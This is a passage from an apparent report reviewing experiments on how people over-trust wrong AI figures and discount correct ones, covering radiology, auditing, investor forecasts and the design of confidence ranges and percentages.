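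The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers compares right suggestions with wrong ones. Right suggestions probably helped, so the loss compared with working alone may be smaller. Trusting the system after ten good suggestions was not foolish, although ten is a small sample. A system that is wrong one time in five would still get ten in a row right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

A more recent experiment used percentages, so it is closer to the case of machine-generated figures. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. In about half of each resident's cases, the researchers had put the estimate in the wrong risk band, typically about 41 percentage points from the estimate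 that matched expert opinion.

Early-stage residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. In malignant cases, where the wrong estimate was too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. A short interpretation appeared beside each percentage, so the residents may have followed the words more than the number. Because they answered by choosing categories, the experiment could not measure how far the percentage moved their own risk estimates.

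Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that marks possible signs of autism in a child's notes and suggests a diagnosis. In the study, 21 clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two of them with the software. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, though the second figure is based on only 10 decisions. Without the software, they were right 66.7% of the time.

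| Task and readers | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written breast cases, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written breast cases, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
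| Autism cases, trainees | 68.8% | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Autism cases, trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% (4 of 6) |

Training helped in all three experiments. Advanced residents gave the AI's wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. Oddly, advanced residents resisted wrong percentages almost completely, while very experienced radiologists often followed wrong categories. The written reports may explain this difference, since they put the findings into words and left less to interpret. The residents also had less reason to trust the AI, because about half of its estimates were wrong and it did not start with ten right ones in a row.

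Doctors were harder to mislead in a study of a working AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 70 judgements, the doctor was right without AI and the AI was wrong. The doctors gave up their right answer in 20 of these (29%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 86 of 240 cases (36%). They were only slightly more likely to switch to a right diagnosis than to a wrong one, which is poor resolution in the sense defined earlier.

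Physicians were better at telling good advice from bad in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). With help from an LLM, 46 physicians raised their accuracy on medical questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted right advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, but gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 35%, a rate that could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 49%. Citations made both kinds of switch more common.

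Training in AI use does not reliably prevent this. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult an LLM whenever they liked. The researchers gave one group LLM advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

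People can also give too much weight to the absence of a warning. In another experiment in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers worked with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In cases where the AI had missed the cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening.

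### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In office work, people who don't know a figure can leave the cell blank. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to leave a question unanswered. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the LLM almost always got them wrong.

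In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in search summaries, and participants declined 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it.

One of the experiments also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI, their average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they answered correctly. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. People using AI therefore missed even some questions they would otherwise have got right.

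Paying people for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment that measured confidence, payment reduced the average number of questions on which people with AI consulted it from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and raised their share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. But they still declined only 2% of the questions, and their confidence hardly changed, at 73.5.

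At those rates, the average paid participant with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents without AI. A participant who declined every question would have lost nothing. In a later experiment, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, and people with AI then declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without AI under the same rule.

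Trusting the AI may have been reasonable, since chatbots answer many everyday questions correctly and the researchers had picked questions that this one would get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people hold back just as rarely when the AI is usually right. None of the questions called for a number, so the experiments do not show that the effect extends to figures. It may well do so, since a plausible number is as easy to copy as a plausible colour.

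### When several AI systems agree

Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer can check it with two others. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, some participants saw predictions from three AI models, and agreement among the models strongly influenced them. The table shows how often participants kept their own correct answer when most or all of the models were wrong.

| Prediction | Two models wrong, one right | All three models wrong |
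|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

People have some reason to follow a unanimous panel of models. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, all three will be right 34.3% of the time and all three wrong 2.7% of the time. A unanimous answer is then right about 93% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single model's.

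The models in this experiment all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors. When participants initially disagreed with the panel, unanimous advice led to only slightly better final answers than split advice. On the income task, 57% of final answers were correct compared with 51%, and the differences on the other two tasks were small enough to be chance. Unanimity made people switch more often, whether the panel was right or wrong.

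These predictions had only two possible answers, so models could easily agree by chance. Exact agreement on a number is much less likely to be chance. If three systems forecast revenue growth independently, and each one's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, their forecasts would match to one decimal place only about once in 2,400 times. If three chatbots all forecast 7.3%, they have probably drawn on the same published forecast, which the analyst is mistaking for three separate opinions. Exact agreement is normal for a figure copied from a company's accounts, though the chatbots may all repeat a mistake in the source.

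### Why experience often fails to correct over-trust

People could learn which figures to trust by seeing which turn out to be right, but they often find out late or never. An analyst who uses a forecast of next year's margin has to wait a year to see whether it was right, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. If a chatbot miscopies a margin from a company's filing, nobody will find out unless somebody checks the filing. If the chatbot gets one figure in 20 wrong and the analyst checks one in ten at random, she will find one error on average and miss nine for every 200 figures she uses. The error she finds may lower her trust for a while, but she will assume the nine she missed are correct.

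The Epic Sepsis Model is software that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes how hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so, with data from 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice the pattern.

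Immediate feedback doesn't always solve the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label.

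The physicians treated 89% of the patients the AI had labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more than others.

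The labels seemed correct partly because of the physicians' own treatment choices. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who looked only at recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To see that it was wrong, she would have to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

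In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. They had left only about six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few cases to compare with.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI, because they knew nothing about the invented disease and doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested. The AI gave labels rather than numbers, but a numerical score could mislead an analyst in the same way. If she lends only to companies with good credit scores, she will never learn how many of the others would have repaid.

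Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to catch its errors. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies during the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or season could also explain the fall.

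## Why people discount correct figures

People who accept too many wrong figures can also give correct ones too little weight. Researchers usually explain this by algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative, especially after seeing the machine err. Most early research is about statistical formulas, which often forecast better than people do. Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that the formulas were 10% more accurate on average.

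### What happens after people see a machine err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five forecasting studies with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how highly real MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Before the main task, some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

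The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not put them off their own forecasts in the same way. The pattern held when people predicted airline traffic, where their error was almost twice the model's, and when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated that study with 1,036 people. It also held when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

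Participants in the first study also estimated how often each set of forecasts would land within 5 percentiles. The last row below shows the actual rates, worked out from the earnings.

| What participants had seen | Belief about the model | Belief about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither perform | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Only themselves | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| Only the model | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
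| Actual rate | 17.8% | 13.8% |

Seeing the model's errors helped people judge it more accurately, but they chose badly because they still greatly overrated themselves. A bank could easily get the same result if it showed its analysts a forecasting tool's error record but not their own.

Beliefs don't fully explain the discounting, though. Across the five studies, most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes the belief that an algorithm is less able from a simple dislike of choosing one. Better information would correct only the belief. The bets on the human may reflect some dislike, but the five-point confidence scale may have hidden small differences in confidence.

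The shift was also smaller than the word "aversion" suggests. In the repeat of the airline study, some participants expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### Why the same people can show aversion and appreciation

In experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), lay people moved further towards numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, but they generally had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. This may explain the apparent conflict with the results above. Dietvorst's participants also began with more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 out of 5 in the first study) and lost it only after seeing its results.

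The two teams also measured reliance differently. Logg and colleagues let people move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues made them choose one forecaster for every bet. Someone who would give a model's figure a weight of 0.4 is using it, but might well bet on her own forecast if she had to choose. A company that asks its staff to accept or reject each forecast may therefore see more aversion than one that lets them adjust it.

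People also seem more likely to choose a model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found this by comparing their first and last studies, though they had not randomly assigned people to the two.

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that err because they often wrongly assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn reduced the aversion. For chatbots the assumption is sometimes right, because a correction that an analyst makes in one conversation may not prevent the same error in a new one.

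*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### How a few confident errors damage trust

A system that states its confidence can lose trust in two ways. It can give a wrong figure with high confidence, such as a chatbot giving a margin of 14.2% with 95% confidence when the filing has 12.4%, and the false number may end up in a report. It can also give the correct 12.4% with only 25% confidence, and the user then discards it or has to look it up.

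Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, compared the two in a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence percentage from a simulated AI. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so participants had only the confidence percentage to go by.

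One group saw only answers whose stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were correct. A second group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more of the first kind. The five wrong answers lowered the average bet by about 1.4 cents. Over the whole experiment, the second group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, while the first group bet 7 cents and judged 89% correctly.

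The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
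| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people gradually got better again at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they hardly raised their bets. The drop in bets after a single error was small enough to be due to chance.

Some loss of trust was sensible, since five of the first 15 confidence ratings had been badly misleading and nobody told participants that the misleading ratings had stopped. The bets also measure trust only indirectly, because people could bet that the AI was wrong. The average session lasted under seven minutes, so "slow recovery" here means over dozens of questions rather than weeks at work.

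Five correct answers with low confidence (10% to 40%) reduced bets less than five confident errors did, but they reduced earnings almost as much. After the disruption, people won 5.2 cents per question if they had seen no misleading ratings, 4.2 cents if they had seen correct answers with low confidence, and 4.0 cents if they had seen confident errors. Over 45 questions, the last two groups lost about 45 and 54 cents relative to the first. A system that reports low confidence in every answer will therefore avoid the worst damage to trust but still leave users worse off.

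Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Trust was partly specific, in Lee and See's sense, but users who see a chatbot miscalculate a growth rate may also place less trust in the figures it copies correctly.

The timing of an error may also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified. Most participants saw exactly one error, at the start, at the end or at a random point. Their trust depended on when the error came and how serious it was, although the system's accuracy was the same. The researchers warn that a company could make a system seem more reliable by arranging for a session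 to end well.

### Investors and forecasts from a machine

In August 2024, researchers asked 1,800 Americans with investing experience what return they expected from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. The average answer was about 8.3%. Participants then read a forecast of 5%, taken from a real Goldman Sachs outlook. The researchers told each participant, at random, that the forecast came from the bank's analysts, from analysts using advanced AI tools, or from an AI model alone, and then asked for a new estimate.

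The measure was similar to the weight of advice, and on average participants closed about 52% of the gap between their first estimate and the forecast. They moved significantly less when analysts had used AI than when analysts had worked alone. The evidence of a discount was weaker for forecasts made by AI alone, although participants rated these the least credible of the three kinds. When the researchers divided each participant's new estimate by how risky that person thought the investment was, the ratio was lower in both AI conditions.

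Two follow-ups with 600 people each gave similar results. People adjusted their estimates somewhat less towards a forecast from ChatGPT than towards one from analysts, though the evidence was weak. When people learned that AI was involved only after reading the forecast and giving their estimates, they then found the forecast less credible.

Investors who knew more about AI discounted it less. The researchers measured this knowledge with five questions about where AI appears in everyday life. With each extra right answer, investors closed about 7 or 8 percentage points more of the gap when analysts had used AI, relative to when analysts worked alone. The researchers did not teach anyone about AI, so investors who scored well may also differ in other ways, and training might not have the same effect.

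The first experiment also included a rough test of aversion after an error. Some participants imagined that the forecaster had cut its forecast from 5% to 3% after six months. They lowered their own expectations, but no more sharply for an AI than for analysts. But a revision is a mild error, and these participants had not lost money because of it.

None of this shows that investors were wrong to discount the forecasts. Nobody knew the right answer when the investors gave their estimates, and people have good reason to distrust one-year stock forecasts from any source.

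### Auditors and evidence from a machine

In auditing, the machine's figure often contradicts the client's. Suppose a bank's management expects to lose $10 million on its loans, but the audit firm's own specialist puts the loss at $16 million. The auditor has to decide how large a correction to propose. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors such contradictory evidence and varied whether it came from a human specialist or the firm's AI system. Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI.

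The gap was larger when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. This is surprising, since people usually trust algorithms more with objective tasks. Perhaps objective inputs made management's number seem reliable, so auditors wanted a stronger reason to overrule it than they thought the AI provided.

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence itself. If so, asking auditors to work through an AI's inputs might lead them to discount its figures less. In a more recent study by Commerford and Ulla, auditors' reliance on AI depended on how their firm described the AI's ability to adapt, according to the Gies College of Business (2025). The wording of an internal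 announcement may therefore affect how much weight auditors give a correct figure.

### Doctors who use AI but give it too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of disease. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' judgements, but the AI's probabilities did not reliably improve them.

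The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, and found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose 10% of similar patients have a disease, the radiologist's reading alone would raise the probability to 30%, and the AI's alone would raise it to 60%. If the two readings rest on entirely separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 85%, which is higher than either because each reading is a separate reason for concern. If the AI's reading reflects everything the radiologist noticed and more, the right answer is 60%. A radiologist who settles on 40% gives the AI too little weight in both cases, and one who settles on 85% in the second case counts the shared evidence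 twice.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, hospitals would usually do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

This discounting is consistent with the finding that radiologists followed planted errors in mammograms, because a doctor who gives every AI figure half the weight it deserves will still shift their judgement towards the wrong ones.

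Doctors using a chatbot have also gained less than the chatbot's own performance would suggest. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 may have discounted good answers, but they may also have asked less useful questions than the researchers did when testing it alone.

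### A familiar score and an unfamiliar one

Clinicians can say they distrust an AI and still follow it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 American clinicians to judge from symptoms and a smartphone photo whether patients had strep throat. For the first four cases, the clinicians also saw the Centor score, a well-known rule that adds up points for signs such as fever and swollen glands. For the next four, they saw a verdict from a mock AI with one of three kinds of supporting information.

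| | Centor score | AI with accuracy statistics | AI with the features behind its verdict | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Stated trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Healthy patients sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI more, yet they rated it as less trustworthy in two of the three versions and ordered more tests to confirm that healthy patients were healthy. In the version that showed similar cases, the differences in trust and testing could be due to chance. Measuring only agreement would not have revealed the clinicians' doubts, which showed up as extra testing.

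The study's design partly explains the higher agreement. The AI gave a plain "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave even infected patients only an 11% to 17% chance of strep, which is hard to interpret as a positive result. The AI was also right every time, so the experiment could not show whether clinicians would have caught its errors. Clinicians did not know the AI was always right, and a test is standard care for suspected strep, so the extra tests were reasonable.

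### What an "AI-generated" label does to a news report

A label is often the only information news readers have about how a figure was produced. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half also saw a line at the end attributing the report to ChatGPT, with a small "AI" icon. The researchers drew their sample at random from postal addresses, so the results describe the British public better than those of most online experiments.

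The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about the same as if one reader in six had marked it down by a full point and the rest had ignored the label. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it or their general worry about misinformation. Telling people beforehand what generative AI is and how publishers use it reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy.

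People in this experiment judged a whole article, and the label did not refer to any figure in it. Such a label leads readers to discount right and wrong numbers alike, because it identifies the origin of the text without showing whether the numbers passed a check. The survey ran in mid-2024, when 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the effect may be different now.

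### When a discount is reasonable

People may have good reason to discount a machine's figure if they have information the machine lacks. Suppose a system forecasts that a company's revenue will grow by 7%, and an analyst has just learned that a customer who accounts for 5% of revenue is leaving. She should cut the forecast to about 2%. If she has no such information about the next company, she should give the machine's forecast full weight. If she distrusted machines in general, she would discount both forecasts, the first too little and the second too much.

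Private knowledge can't explain the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, because their model and their participants had the same data. The participants' forecasts of student success correlated at only 0.16 with the outcomes, compared with 0.53 for the model's. Private knowledge can explain only part of why the radiologists underweighted the AI. The clinical history helped them, so they could know useful things that the AI did not, but they underweighted it by more than that could justify.

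Ba Srada and colleagues studied 461 virtual urgent-care visits. Reviewers rated 77.1% of an AI's initial recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians' final ones. The AI's recommendation was better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%. The AI was stronger on warning signs and guidelines, but physicians were better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department, which suggests one thing doctors can add. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the study left out cases in which the AI had low confidence, so the comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage.

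Liability is a separate reason for caution, and it justifies checking a machine's figure but not replacing it with a less accurate one. Suppose a figure has a 2% chance of being wrong and an error would cost the person who signs it off $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so a $100 check is well worth it if it catches most errors. But if her own estimate would be wrong 5% of the time, using it instead would raise the expected loss to $2,500.

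That changes if others blame her more for trusting a machine than for making her own mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues cite evidence that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. If colleagues forgave her own error, so that it cost her only $10,000, she would expect to lose $500 by using her own judgement and $1,000 by using the machine's. It would then make sense for her to ignore the better figure, even though this would be bad for her clients or patients.

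How often this happens is unclear. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 clinical studies and found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test its effects. In Commerford's experiment, liability should have encouraged auditors to make larger corrections, since an auditor who accepts a client's inflated number can be sued when it proves wrong. They may have worried that an AI's evidence would be harder to defend to the client or a court, but a smaller correction would increase their legal risk if the AI was right.

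## Ranges and confidence percentages shown beside a figure

Right and wrong figures look alike on the screen, which makes it hard for users to avoid following wrong ones or discounting right ones. Developers often respond by showing the system's uncertainty about each figure as a range, a percentage or a short list of possible answers. These markers mean different things, and none covers every way a figure can be wrong.

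### What each marker means and how systems compute it

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual outcome a stated share of the time. One way to compute it is from past errors. Suppose a developer knows how far off each of 99 earlier growth forecasts was, and none of them were used to build the system. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 0.8 percentage points. If the next forecast is 5.7%, its 90% interval is 5.7% plus or minus 0.8 points, or 4.9% to 6.5%.

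The new miss and the 99 old ones make 100. If the new forecast is like the old ones, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain that it works with any model, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. But the old and new cases must be interchangeable, and a recession could easily break that condition.

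A confidence percentage is the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. A typical classification model gives each possible answer a score, with all the scores adding up to 1, and the software displays the highest score as a percentage. These scores don't necessarily match how often the model is right, but developers can correct them by testing the model on cases held back from training. If answers with a score of 90% are right only 75% of the time in those cases, the software can display 75% instead.

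A prediction set is a list that should contain the right answer a stated share of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient who has disease A, B, C or D, and for whom the software lists B and D at the 95% level. To build the list, a developer could take 99 patients with known diagnoses and look up the probability the model gave to each one's true disease. Suppose that probability was at least 15% for 95 of them. For the next patient, the software then lists every disease with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives B 48%, D 40%, C 7% and A 5%, the list is B and D. The list might have one disease in a clearer case and three in a less clear one. Raising the level makes the lists longer, and at 100% they would include every disease and be useless.

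### What a forecast of 5.7% tells the reader

Suppose the system makes 100 forecasts like the one above, each with its own 90% interval. About 90 of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals. If the forecasts are independent, any count from 84 to 96 would be unsurprising, but a count of 70 would mean the intervals are too narrow.

The width of the interval matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a company must grow by at least 5% to keep a loan, and its forecast growth is 5.7%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, an interval of 4.9% to 6.5% implies about an 8% chance that it will fall short, while an interval of 3.7% to 7.7% implies about a 28% chance. A lender might well treat the two cases differently, although the forecast is the same.

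The interval does not show whether the chatbot copied the number correctly. Suppose the forecasting model produced 7.5%, and the chatbot swapped the digits and added the usual 0.8 points on either side. The screen shows 5.7%, with a range of 4.9% to 6.5%. The result looks as careful as a correct one, but the range excludes the model's forecast. A range makes even less sense beside last year's growth, which the company has already reported. The risk there is a copying mistake, which takes a fidelity check to catch because past forecasting errors do not measure it.

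### How people misread the numbers

Even specialists apply an average to the individual case. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* says that a patient whose list of possible diseases is B and D has one of the two "with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues call this reading a mistake, because the 95% is a long-run average over all patients. They compare it to a mistake that researchers make with the confidence intervals in their own papers. Suppose the list contains the true disease for 99% of patients with ordinary symptoms, who make up four-fifths of the total, but for only 79% of the rest. The overall rate is 95%, but for unusual patients the list misses the disease about one time in five, and the doctor still sees "95%".

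Percentages are also open to interpretation. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium.

Sometimes the percentage shown isn't the probability that the answer is right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system that judged one claim to be false "with 31% certainty". The researchers had calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. On an entropy-based scale from 0% for a coin toss to 100% for complete certainty, a score of 31% would correspond to a probability of about 82% that the claim is false. Most readers, however, would take "31% certainty" to mean that the claim was probably true.

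### When a marker can improve a decision

To be useful, a confidence marker has to be higher for figures that are more likely to be right. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A system that is right 70% of the time and prints "70%" beside every figure is well calibrated, but its percentages don't help users tell which figures are more likely to be right. Users also have to understand the marker, and it has to direct their doubt to figures for which they can do better than the machine. Otherwise, they will only replace its answers with worse ones.

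In an invented example, a machine produces 100 figures. It marks 50 of them "90%", and 45 of those are right. It marks the other 50 "60%", and 30 of those are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. A specialist and a generalist both understand the scores, so they accept the figures marked 90% and replace the rest with their own estimates. On those harder figures, the specialist is right 80% of the time and the generalist 50%.

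| | Right figures accepted (of 75) | Wrong figures accepted (of 25) | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Specialist | 45 | 5 | 85 |
| Generalist | 45 | 5 | 70 |

Both readers accept half the figures, so their average reliance is the same. They also distinguish right figures from wrong ones equally well, each accepting 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Only their final accuracy differs, and the generalist would have been more accurate if they had ignored the marks.

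In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people online to predict from eight personal details whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. They designed the task so that people and the model would do about equally well, and they paid for accuracy. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. This helped them match their trust to the model's reliability from case to case, but it did not make their final predictions more accurate. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), this was because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. Only 36 people saw the scores, so a small gain could also have gone undetected.

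Copied figures differ from forecasts because even a generalist can check them against the filing. If she checks the 50 figures with low confidence scores, she will find 20 of the 25 errors, whereas checking 50 at random would find 12 or 13. A confidence score for copied figures could therefore be useful to someone who cannot forecast better than the machine.

### Ranges that made people agree with the model

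In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rents of seven flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After each guess, participants saw a model's estimate and could revise their own. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a curve of likely rents, which was narrow (a standard deviation of $80), wide ($250), lopsided or two-humped.

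Wide curves should have made people rely on the model less. For someone whose own guesses have a standard deviation of $250, the formula given earlier puts the best weight on the model's estimate at about 0.91 with the narrow curve and 0.50 with the wide one. But people who saw a wide curve ended up at least as close to the model's estimate as people who saw no curve. This was true even of the two-humped curve, which put very little probability on the estimate itself.

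McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty persuades people to agree with a model, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The experiment also measured only average reliance. The bonus went to participants whose answers were closest to the model's, as if the model were always right, so the experiment could not show whether the uncertainty curves made people more accurate.

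Ranges have improved outcomes when people could take a precaution. McGrath and colleagues cite an experiment by Roulston and colleagues in which people used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads. Error bars around the forecast helped them earn more, but explicit probabilities added no further benefit. Participants had to judge when salt was worth its price rather than improve on the forecast, and that judgment depends on the spread of possible outcomes.

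### A certainty score that carried no information

Warren and colleagues showed 208 online participants eight claims each, with an AI's verdict and certainty score for every claim. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers had picked the claims so that the AI was equally accurate above and below 50% certainty.

| AI verdicts | Share used |
|---|---|
| High certainty | 62.6% |
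| Low certainty | 46.5% |
| Correct | 73.4% |
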